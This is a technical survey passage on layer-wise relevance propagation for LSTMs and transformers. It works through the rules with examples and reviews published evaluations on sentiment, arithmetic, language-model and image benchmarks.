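
A sigmoid is positive for every finite total, so this expression can be zero only if z_s = 0. The nearest root point therefore keeps the gate's total as it is and sets the signal's total to zero. The expansion around it has two terms:

gate: C · σ′(z_g) · tanh(0) · (z_g − z_g) = 0

signal: C · σ(z_g) · z_s

A root with a different gate total would assign no relevance to the gate either, because tanh(0) is zero. So the choice of root matters much less here than for a weighted sum, where different roots lead to different rules.

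The signal's term does not exactly equal the relevance, however, because it contains z_s instead of tanh(z_s). The difference is small when z_s is 0.2, but when z_s is 2, the term is more than twice the relevance (tanh(2) is about 0.96). Arras and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and note that it disappears if the LSTM uses the identity or a ReLU instead of the hyperbolic tangent.

The argument also depends on expanding in the totals rather than the activations. In the activations, the product of gate and signal is zero when either factor is zero, and expanding around a gate of zero would assign all the relevance to the gate. No total makes a sigmoid gate exactly zero, which rules out that root, but a total of −10 already brings the gate down to 0.00005. The argument also changes the signal while holding the gate fixed, although both depend on the same word and the same previous output.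 There may be no word that would make the signal zero without also changing the gate.

Still, the roots of the different products are more consistent with each other than the roots of separate ReLU neurons. If every signal is zero, the memory and the final output stay at zero whatever the gates' values, so the score is just the bias of the top layer. In a two-way classifier without that bias, the score is then zero, the point of maximal uncertainty, and the signal-takes-all rule measures relevance from this state. However, the signals have their own biases, which can write to the memory even if every word is represented by a list of zeros.

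### How far back relevance reaches

At each step back in time, the forget gate reduces what remains of an older signal. If signals depend only on the current word, as Arras and colleagues assume for simplicity, the relevance of the product from n steps earlier is

Rₜ₋ₙ = C · (kₜ · kₜ₋₁ · … · kₜ₋ₙ₊₁) · (iₜ₋ₙ · sₜ₋ₙ)

where C is now the memory cell's final relevance divided by its value. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, a signal from ten steps back keeps 35 percent of the relevance it would have had as the latest word, and a signal from fifty steps back keeps 0.5 percent. At 0.99, the signal from fifty steps back still keeps 61 percent.

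The explanation is accurate here, although Arras and colleagues describe this fading as a problem. If an early word should have mattered more, the error is in the LSTM, because its memory cell multiplied the old signal by the same forget gates, leaving only 0.5 percent of it in the memory that produces the score.

### Film reviews and negation

For the 2017 test, Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM that other researchers had already trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. One LSTM reads the sentence forwards, another reads it backwards, and a linear layer combines their final outputs. Each LSTM has 60 memory cells. The network correctly classified 46.3 percent of the 2,210 test sentences into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". With the neutral sentences removed and only two classes, positive and negative, its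 accuracy was 82.9 percent.

The experiment deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words, by replacing the numbers that represent those words with zeros. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, deletion started with the words most relevant to the true class, which should make the network fail. If the network had classified it wrongly, deletion started with the least relevant words, which should help the network recover. The experiment compared LRP with sensitivity analysis (the squared derivatives) and with the average of ten runs of random deletion.

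LRP had the strongest effect in both cases. On the wrongly classified sentences, sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion. Its lowest values belong to words with hardly any influence, whereas the lowest LRP relevances belong to words that count as evidence against the true class. Arras and colleagues also tried a version of LRP that redistributes the biases' relevance to the neurons in the layer below, but it did slightly worse than leaving that relevance with the biases.

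The two methods also gave different words as the most relevant for "very positive". The LRP list began with "funnier", "charm" and "polished", and the sensitivity list with "broken-down", "wall" and "execution". But "wall" was also in the top ten for LRP, which may reflect the network's own errors, since it was wrong about more than half of the sentences.

A word's relevance in the LSTM can change sign with the context, whereas its term in a linear bag-of-words classifier has the same sign in every text. When the class being explained was "very negative", negations before "worth", "funny" or "good" had positive relevance, but "n't" before "waste" and "not" before "horrible" had negative relevance.

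Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, measured this pattern on many short phrases with words of similar meaning. They selected the phrases using the network's own predictions, so that its mistakes would not blur the averages. Each relevance refers to the class that the network predicted:

| Type of phrase | Predicted class | Average relevances | Phrases |
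|---|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | negative | 2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

In "not good", the negation accounts for the negative prediction and "good" counts against it. In "not very good", "very" also counts against the prediction because it strengthens "good".

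The network misclassified the sentence "it never fails to engage us". Arras and colleagues conclude from the heatmap that it did not take "never" into account, and they suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" masked it. The wrong answer makes this plausible, but the heatmap alone could not establish it, because under the signal-takes-all rule a word that only opens or closes gates gets no relevance, however much it affects the score.

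### Other methods on the same network

The 2019 comparison also repeated the deletion test with more methods. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records how much the score or the probability falls. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits the forward pass into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part that comes from everything else. This time Arras and colleagues removed up to three words completely and rescaled the average change in accuracy, so that random deletion is 0 and occlusion with probabilities is 100:

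| Method | Most relevant words first | Least relevant words first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, in proportion to value | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, in proportion to absolute value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal shares | −3 | 3 |

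Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it measures nearly the same thing as the test. LRP performs nearly as well for the most relevant words, with much less computation.

For the least relevant words, LRP and occlusion with scores both have only half the effect of occlusion with probabilities. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions of occlusion to the fact that a class's score, unlike its probability, involves no comparison with the other classes. The same explanation may apply to LRP, which also started from a single class score.

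The gap between 97 and 66 also shows that LRP differs from gradient times input in an LSTM, although the two are the same in a ReLU network under the basic rule. The three rules that share relevance with the gates do little or no better than random deletion.

### Adding and subtracting

The correct relevances are known for simple arithmetic, unlike for a film review. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs on sequences of numbers, two of which were in a separate channel. One task was to add these two numbers, and the other was to subtract the second from the first. For subtraction, the correct relevances are the first number itself, the second number with its sign reversed, and zero for everything else.

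Each LSTM had a single memory cell and 17 weights and biases in total. The researchers trained 50 networks per task on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers, then tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 numbers. The mean squared error on the test sequences stayed below 0.0001. Because the networks predicted almost perfectly, wrong relevances must come mainly from the explanation method.

On addition, the signal-takes-all rule, gradient times input, occlusion and contextual decomposition all produced relevances with a correlation above 0.999 with the two numbers. The rules that share relevance with the gates reached at most 0.51. Subtraction was harder:

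| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |
| LRP, equal shares | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| LRP, in proportion to value | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
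| LRP, in proportion to absolute value | 0.012 | −0.230 | 15.1% |

An LSTM has to keep track of which number came first to subtract, but not to add. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the networks were never trained on a sequence with one of the two numbers missing. For contextual decomposition, they suspect the cause is its linear approximation of the gates, which becomes inaccurate when a gate is almost fully open or closed.

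Gradient times input does nearly as well as LRP on this test, but the sentiment test separates them. The researchers also treat success at arithmetic as necessary but not sufficient, since a network with one memory cell is far simpler than a classifier of film reviews. In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues report that the signal-takes-all rule gives worse results when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suspect that larger networks also store the numbers in their gates, and observed that adding only positive numbers can have the same effect.

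### When the gate holds the information

The chapter gives the example of a simple game in which an agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a Moneybag and several Coins. Coins count only if the agent collects them after the Moneybag, and it receives the whole reward at the end. An LSTM learned to predict the reward from the sequence of events and moves. It stored the Moneybag in its memory and used that memory to open the input gate of a Coin counter.

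When Arras and colleagues applied the signal-takes-all rule, the Coins received relevance and the Moneybag received none. When they split relevance between signal and gate, either equally or in proportion to their values, the Moneybag and the moves that led to it also received relevance. A small amount of relevance remained at the input gate of the first step.

Suppose the gate is 0 before the Moneybag and 1 afterwards, each Coin sends a signal of 1, and the agent collects three Coins after the Moneybag, so the count is 3. The signal-takes-all rule gives each Coin 1 and the Moneybag 0, although the reward would be 0 without the Moneybag. Equal shares give each Coin 0.5 and the Moneybag 1.5, which are also the Shapley values relative to a game in which none of the four events occurred.

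Equal shares therefore make sense when a closed gate is the natural starting point. In a standard LSTM it usually isn't, because a gate with a total of zero is half open. If relevance reaches such a gate, the basic rule divides it by a total close to zero. Ancona and colleagues found the same difficulty with sigmoid neurons in image classifiers. This difficulty is a likely reason the sharing rules did poorly on sentiment and arithmetic.

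The Moneybag example does not directly refute the root-point argument, because this LSTM also used a sigmoid for the signal. A product of two sigmoids is never zero, so it has no root, and the argument cannot be used to decide how to divide it. But the practical objection also applies to standard LSTMs. A relevance of zero can mean either that an event had no influence or that it acted only through gates, and the heatmap does not show which.

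### LSTMs that are easier to explain

If a gate carries information that LRP cannot show, one can change the network instead of the rule. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, describe a modified LSTM for this purpose, which the 2019 chapter adopts. The main changes are:

- The forget gate is always 1, so old signals do not fade.
- The signal is always positive, so that contributions to a memory cell cannot cancel.
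- The signal depends only on the current input, not on the network's earlier output.
- The input and output gates depend only on the earlier output, so the current input can enter the memory only through the signal.

A memory cell that never forgets and only adds positive amounts would keep growing even at empty time steps. Negative biases slow this growth. With a bias of −3 for both the signal and the input gate, an empty step adds about 0.002 before scaling, compared with 0.25 without the biases.

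The final memory is now the sum of all gated signals, and a memory cell with relevance R divides it among them as

Rₜ = iₜsₜ / (i₁s₁ + … + i_T s_T) · R

This formula contains no forget gates and no cancelling terms, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network may use its gates even though they receive no relevance. This happened with the Moneybag, in a game where the network already had no forget or output gates. Another version has no gates and only adds up the signals, which removes the problem of products.

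Using a simplified version means training a different network, so it helps a developer who is still choosing a model but not someone who wants to explain an LSTM already in use. Arras and colleagues say that the simplified versions can potentially solve the same problems but may need more memory cells.

### Redistributing delayed rewards

*RUDDER* is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end of a long game, it is hard to tell which actions led to it. RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the total reward from the whole sequence of situations and actions, then divides the prediction among the steps. The agent learns from each step's share as if it were a reward received at that step.

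Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider three ways to divide an LSTM's prediction of the final reward among the steps of a game, including LRP and integrated gradients. In the third, which they prefer and use in their experiments, the LSTM predicts the final reward after every step, and each step receives the change in the prediction. LRP and integrated gradients also use what happens later in the game, so the reward they give the same action may vary a great deal from one game to another.

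The third method also differs from LRP in its starting value, which is the average reward rather than a prediction of zero. Suppose games with a Moneybag and Coins earn 2 on average, and an agent that has just picked up the Moneybag can expect to earn 4. The Moneybag then receives 2 at once, even if the agent later collects no Coins and loses that amount again.

RUDDER learned faster than every method it was compared with in three artificial tasks with delayed rewards. On 52 Atari games, adding it to a standard learning algorithm sped up learning in 32 and slowed it in 20. Final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23. These results support the idea of redistributing rewards, but they are not evidence for LRP, because the experiments didn't use it. Even if they had, the evidence would be weak. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing a reward never changes which strategy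 is best, as long as the total stays the same, so poor relevances would slow the agent down without giving it the wrong goal.

### Recurrent networks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the signal-takes-all rule. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, apply it to networks that keep a separate memory for each person or object and update it whenever that person or object interacts with another. A gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, updates the memory. The researchers use the gamma rule with γ = 0.1 for the weighted sums.

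In the simulation, a disease spread among 500 people, five of whom were infected at the start. At each step, 20 pairs met. An infected person passed on the disease with a probability of 0.1 if both wore masks and 0.9 otherwise. The network correctly predicted whether a person was infected in 81.6 percent of cases. Even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would have reached only about 84 percent.

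An explanation should find the chain of meetings through which the infection reached a person. In the example that Xiong and colleagues show, LRP placed every meeting of the most probable chain among its twenty most relevant events. The other methods, and a version of LRP that left out the memory updates, found the last few meetings at best. This suggests that LRP found the earlier meetings because it followed relevance back through the memory. None of the methods found the less probable chains, perhaps because the network needed only one chain to make its prediction. Over the whole test, LRP with the memory updates also recovered significantly more of the chains than the other methods.

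Not every recent application goes through the gates step by step. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how long equipment will keep working, considers the detailed propagation beyond its scope. It divides the relevance of each LSTM neuron h among the inputs i according to the absolute size of their weights:

Rᵢ = Σₕ |wᵢₕ| / (Σₖ |wₖₕ|) · Rₕ

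The paper calls this formula LRP-0, a common name for the basic rule, but the basic rule multiplies each weight by the input's value and this formula does not. If two inputs have weights of 3 and −1, the formula gives them 75 and 25 percent of the neuron's relevance whatever their values are, even if the first input is zero. The formula conserves relevance, but it leaves out the gates, the memory and the sign of each contribution.

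## How has the method been carried over to transformers?

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, rather than one by one like an LSTM, and uses an operation called attention to pass information between them. Most of its other layers are weighted sums and activation functions, which the feedforward rules cover. Attention and layer normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, needed new rules.

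*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application, used LRP to measure how much each attention head (one copy of the attention operation) mattered, so it passed relevance back only as far as the heads rather than to the input words.

### Where conservation breaks

An attention head computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token in the text, which gives one number per token, the match mᵢ. The softmax turns the matches into attention weights pᵢ, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

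y = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

In a small example, a text has two tokens, A and B, and each query, key and value is a single number. The query is 1, the keys are 1.10 and 0, and the values are 2 and −2. The matches are 1.10 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. This output is the score of a two-way classifier.

Gradient times input gives 1.5 to A's value and −0.5 to B's, which already add up to the score. But the query and A's key also affect the score, through the attention weights, and each gets about 0.82, bringing the total to about 2.65. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that conservation can fail this way whenever the matches vary together with the numbers the head adds up, which is likely because both depend on the same tokens.

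Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every input doubles the numerator and almost exactly doubles the denominator, so the output hardly changes. Summed over the inputs, gradient times input measures the effect of scaling them all together, so the total relevance it assigns them is almost zero. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of the relevance that remains is ε / (variance + ε). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, that is about one millionth.

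### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues address this by treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum. In the example, the basic rule gives 1.5 to A's value, −0.5 to B's, and nothing to the query or the keys. This is the signal-takes-all rule for LSTMs, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal.

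Layer normalisation also becomes a weighted sum. The inputs 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. The first output is half of the first input minus half of the second. If that output has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. As with LSTM gates, software can apply both rules through an ordinary gradient computation.

Ali and colleagues tested their rules on seven text data sets and two graph data sets. On the two data sets where they checked conservation, the relevances added up to nearly the score, with small differences that they attribute to biases. With plain gradient times input, the total on one of these two data sets tended to fall as the score rose.

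For the texts, they also started from a row of placeholder tokens, restored the real words in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Higher values are better:

| Held fixed | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Hate detection in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient times input) | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
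| Normalisation factors | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Holding both the attention weights and the normalisation factors constant gave the best result on all nine data sets, but most of the gain came from the normalisation factors. Holding only the attention weights constant made the result on IMDB slightly worse. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that this early version also lacked an LRP rule for the activation functions in the feedforward blocks between the attention layers.

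Like its LSTM counterpart, the rule can assign zero relevance to an input that affects the prediction. In the example, the query's relevance is 0, yet setting only the query to 0 changes both attention weights to 0.5 and lowers the score from 1 to 0, the point of maximal uncertainty.

### Passing relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance reach the queries and keys. Their method, also called AttnLRP, handles an attention head in four steps:

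1. Divide the output's relevance among the products pᵢvᵢ with the epsilon rule.
2. Give half of each product's relevance to the value and half to the attention weight.
3. Pass the relevance of the weights through the softmax to the matches.
4. Give half of each match's relevance to the query and half to the key.

The rule for the third step comes from a Taylor expansion of the softmax around the actual matches. If Rᵢ is the relevance of weight pᵢ, the match mᵢ receives

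mᵢ · (Rᵢ − pᵢ · Σₖ Rₖ)

In the example, the products have relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, so the attention weights get 0.75 and −0.25, or 0.5 in total. A's match then receives 1.10 · (0.75 − 0.75 · 0.5), which is about 0.412. B's match is 0, so it receives nothing. The remaining 0.088 goes to a bias. The two methods divide the score of 1 as follows:

| Part of the head | Weights held fixed | AttnLRP |
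|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of B | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Query | 0 | 0.206 |
| Key of A | 0 | 0.206 |
| Key of B | 0 | 0 |
| Bias of the softmax | 0 | 0.088 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

Achtibat and colleagues defend the bias by pointing out that the softmax returns equal weights even when every match is zero, so the matches can account for only part of its output. Some earlier variants of LRP assigned the rest to the matches too. A match of zero could then receive relevance, and the next step back would divide by zero. When Achtibat and colleagues used two such variants to explain an answer about Mount Everest, the relevances reached 10¹⁵ in magnitude, whereas with AttnLRP or fixed weights they stayed between −4 and 4.

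Splitting each product equally gives the Shapley value relative to a state in which both factors are zero. As with an LSTM's half-open gates, this is an odd starting point, because an attention weight is never exactly zero. If all matches were zero, the weights in the example would be 0.5. AttnLRP therefore does not measure from the undecided state that a query of 0 produces, and the query gets only about a fifth of the score.

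The keys' relevances also depend on an arbitrary constant. Adding 1 to both keys raises both matches by 1 and leaves the attention weights and the score unchanged. But the relevance of A's match rises from 0.41 to 0.79 and that of B's match falls from 0 to −0.38, while their total stays the same. Two models that always return the same scores can therefore assign different relevances to the same word, as can also happen when the same weights are added to every class.

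For layer normalisation, AttnLRP still treats the scaling factor as fixed. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from an expansion around an input of zero. That point is a root, but the slope there can be far larger than the factor for the actual input. With an ε of 0.000001, the slope at zero is 1,000, compared with a factor of about 1 for an input with a variance of 1. The derivation works only because it rescales the result to conserve relevance.

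### How much the softmax rule adds

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with fixed attention weights on four models. For the first two, they removed tokens or image patches in order of relevance and measured the area between the curves for least relevant first and most relevant first. For the other two, which answered questions about a passage, they counted how often the most relevant token lay in the annotated answer:

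| Model and data | Gradient times input | Weights held fixed | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB reviews (area) | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia (area) | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet photographs (area) | 0.80 | 2.53, or 6.06 with the gamma rule | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions (share correct) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions (share correct) | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

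On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, nearly all of the improvement came from the gamma rule, which AttnLRP also used there. Achtibat and colleagues therefore recommend skipping the softmax when propagating relevance through standard vision transformers if speed matters. They saw no comparable noise in the language models' heatmaps and used the epsilon rule for those.

The largest gain was on Mixtral, which also uses a softmax to choose among several feedforward blocks for each token. But AtMan, a method that suppresses tokens inside the attention layers, did better on Mixtral at marking an area that overlapped with the annotated answer (0.83 against 0.72). This test assumes that the model uses nothing outside the annotated answer, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not entirely accurate.

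### Does relevance for word order get lost?

Attention by itself treats a text as an unordered set, so a transformer needs information about each token's position. Some models add numbers that encode position to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier versions of LRP ignore these encodings and so lose the relevance that belongs to position.

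Suppose a word's embedding contributes 3 to an input, its position contributes −1, and their sum, 2, has a relevance of 2. Bakish and colleagues use the epsilon rule to assign a relevance of 3 to the word and −1 to the position. Reporting only the word's share would break conservation, because the shares must add up to 2.

But relevance isn't lost if the explanation covers the sum of the word and position embeddings. Ali and colleagues checked conservation on embeddings that already included the position, which in this example would give a relevance of 2. The relevance of position is then mixed with that of the word, so the explanation can't show whether a word mattered for its meaning or its place.

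Rotary encoding adds position information to the queries and keys, which receive no relevance if the attention weights are held fixed. AttnLRP gives them relevance, but assigns all of it to the tokens and none to their positions. Bakish and colleagues treat each rotation as a factor in a product and give it half of the product's relevance, with a separate position for each layer. They prove that this conserves relevance, and use simplified examples to argue that the earlier rules give unfaithful explanations of tasks that depend heavily on position.

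Their final heatmap again violates conservation, because it adds only the positive relevances of each word and its positions. In the example, it would show 3 instead of 2 and omit the evidence against the class.

Bakish and colleagues tested their method on classifiers, the language model LLaMA 3 and the vision transformer DeiT. They report significantly better results than AttnLRP in both language and vision, and say that using position alone sometimes beat standard methods. The comparison with AttnLRP isolates the value of the positional rules only if both methods use the same positive sum.

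### One rule for each operation

New architectures keep combining familiar operations in new ways. According to *Always Keep Your Promises*, the library for AttnLRP supports only a fixed list of model families, such as Llama and BERT, and needs a modified copy of each model. The paper instead proposes DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to individual operations, such as additions and matrix products. It follows the graph of operations that machine-learning software already records to compute gradients.

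This graph doesn't store everything that LRP needs. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to each input, so the software doesn't need to store a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of the sum. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division, and the paper calls this postponed step a promise. It continues down the graph until it finds stored values, uses them to recompute a and b, and passes on the relevance.

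DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 99.92 percent of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including the speech recogniser Whisper and Mamba, which is not a transformer. But having a rule for an operation is not enough. The rule for addition ignores the signs of the terms, as the absolute-size scheme for linear classifiers does. If a is 3, b is −1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, the shares are 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the epsilon rule would give 3 and −1. Transformers contain an addition around every attention and feedforward block, so this choice of rule can affect the signs throughout a heatmap.

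DynamicLRP's results look favourable in its developers' own tests. On the image network VGG, it scored 1.77 on the area between removal curves, against 1.69 for a specialised implementation, and the results on a vision transformer were equivalent. The token it rated most relevant matched the answer in 93.70 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06 percent for Flan-T5-large. The efficiency tests used models with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

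### Components inside a language model

LRP assigns relevance to every neuron between the output and the inputs, so it can also help locate the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. The usual way to test a part is activation patching, which replaces the part's activation with its activation on another prompt and measures how the output changes. Patching requires a separate run for each part.

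Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP, defined by R = a · ρ for an activation a with relevance R:

estimated change = (a_other − a) · ρ

Relevance patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Its reference point is a second prompt that the user chooses, whereas ordinary LRP uses an activation of zero.

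In the attention example with fixed weights, ρ is 0.75 for A's value. If that value is −2 in the other prompt, the estimated change is −4 · 0.75 = −3. The estimate is exact, because the output would fall from 1 to −2. But ρ is 0 for the query, so the estimate misses any change that affects the output only by redirecting attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the fixed-weight rule as their rule for attention.

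One test of relevance patching used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to", where the model should continue with "Tom". The other prompt in each pair swaps the names, and the quantity to explain is the difference between the scores of the two names. On eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, relevance patching agreed better with activation patching than the gradient version did. For the outputs of the feedforward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for the gradient version.

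Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their own method, but they compared its results with those of actual interventions. The prompts all follow three similar templates, so the correlation may be lower for less regular text. In a second test, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, relevance patching performed about as well as integrated gradients and needed less computation.

Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find individual relevant neurons in the language model Phi-1.5. For a prompt about where ice bears live, which the model completed with "Arctic", one relevant neuron responded to sentences about cold. They switched that neuron off and strongly amplified a second one, associated with sweets, and the model placed the bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the result doesn't show how much switching off the first contributed to the new answer.

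A larger experiment had mixed results. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) used AttnLRP to select neurons in LLaMA2-7B that seemed specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese, then masked them by setting their outputs to zero. Masking the Vietnamese neurons reduced accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37.2 to 22.3 percent, but accuracy on the English test also fell, from 45.8 to 35.2 percent. Le and Li say that their method consistently beat the alternatives, but masking the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese result by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the same number of random neurons.

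Relevance can also serve as a target. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* adjusts a model's keys and values while it describes an image, so that AttnLRP assigns more relevance to the image and less to the text. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, average accuracy on questions about whether an object is present rose from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. The share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52 to 42.7 percent, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects. Relevance was therefore useful as a control signal, though these results don't establish that each image patch had the right share.

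### Comparisons by developers of other methods

Two papers from 2026 that promote other methods present LRP less favourably, though neither settles how well it explains a prediction. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) report that their method identifies important input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct better than existing methods. They compared it with gradients, integrated gradients, attention weights and two other techniques, but not with any version of LRP. Their method is closely related to LRP. It divides relevance among queries, keys and values with adjustable weights, and it borrows the softmax step from AttnLRP, which they call stable but non-conservative.

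*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) included AttnLRP in a comparison on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a method can find the components responsible for a language model's answers. The benchmark keeps the components that the method ranks highest, replaces the activations of the others with those from another prompt, and measures how much of the score difference between the right and wrong answers remains. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Arora and colleagues themselves adjusted the competing methods' settings, and their own method significantly outperformed all of them.

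Their method has an advantage on this benchmark because it learns to rank the components by training on nearly the same task, whereas AttnLRP divides the score without such training. But their method doesn't return shares that add up to the score, so it can't replace LRP for someone who wants a decomposition.

A method can also score well on the benchmark's main measure without giving a faithful account of the whole model. A value of 1 means that the kept components reproduce the full model's score difference, and Arora and colleagues' method reached 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next entry. On average, the components it kept therefore produced a much larger score difference in favour of the right answer than the full model did, presumably because the method had excluded components that reduced that difference. LRP would give such components negative relevance. Arora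 and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit, and they add a second one that records how often the kept components still give the right answer the higher score.

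## Do the relevances show what the classifier uses?

Relevances can add up to the score even when they are assigned to the wrong pixels. The usual check is a perturbation test, in which researchers alter the inputs that a heatmap ranks highest, run the classifier again and record how far the score or accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the classifier relied on those inputs.

### Flipping pixels in handwritten digits

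Bach and colleagues tested LRP in this way on a network with three hidden layers of 1,296 ReLU neurons each, which classified 99.2 percent of handwritten digits correctly. Black pixels had the value 1 and white pixels −1, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying it by −1. They chose this coding so that white areas could also count as evidence, because the basic rule would have given white pixels no relevance if they were coded as 0.

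They computed average predictions over 983 fours and 1,011 threes, and flipped the pixels in different orders:

| Pixels flipped first | Result |
|---|---|
| Blank pixels with the highest relevance for the correct class | The correct class loses support quickly |
| Any pixels with the highest relevance for the correct class | The correct class loses support quickly |
| Pixels with relevance closest to zero | The correct class loses support very slowly |
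| Pixels with the most negative relevance for a wrong class | The correct class loses support, and some threes pass for eights |

The blank pixels mattered because a three is open on the left where an eight is closed. Filling in the most relevant blank pixels turned threes into eights. Bach and colleagues conclude that an object's outline is not always a good standard for judging a heatmap, since a heatmap confined to the pen strokes would have missed this evidence.

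Pushing fours towards nines worked less well. Flipping the pixels that counted against "nine" produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for "nine" rose only moderately. In a further test on all ten digits, flipping the most relevant pixels eventually made another class win, while flipping pixels with relevance near zero had a much slower effect.

Bach and colleagues admit that digits mildly favour their method, because a network can learn them well and probably uses shapes similar to the ones people use. The test also favours the basic rule when the classifier is linear. Flipping pixel i then changes the score by −2wᵢxᵢ, which is twice the pixel's term with its sign reversed, so flipping pixels in order of their terms lowers the score as fast as possible. In a deep network, this order isn't guaranteed to be the best, so the quick fall there is evidence that the relevances show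 what the network uses.

### Noise patches in photographs

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the most relevant patch with random colours, then the next, up to 100 patches. This altered 15.7 percent of the image. They measured the result by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

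AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the sum runs from k = 0 to L, and the result is averaged over all images. Suppose a score of 10 falls to 6, 5 and 4 after three replacements. The differences from the original score are 0, 4, 5 and 6, so the AOPC is 3.75. If the score falls to 9, 7 and 4 instead, it ends at the same value, but the AOPC is only 2.5 because the most important patches were replaced later.

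The comparison used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three, and its epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Deconvolution, which sends a signal backward through the network's weights and discards its negative part at every ReLU, came next, and sensitivity analysis came last. Samek and colleagues plot these results as curves relative to a random order and give no numerical AOPC values. Samek, Wiegand and Müller likewise report that GoogleNet's classification score fell faster with LRP than with sensitivity analysis on 5,040 ImageNet images.

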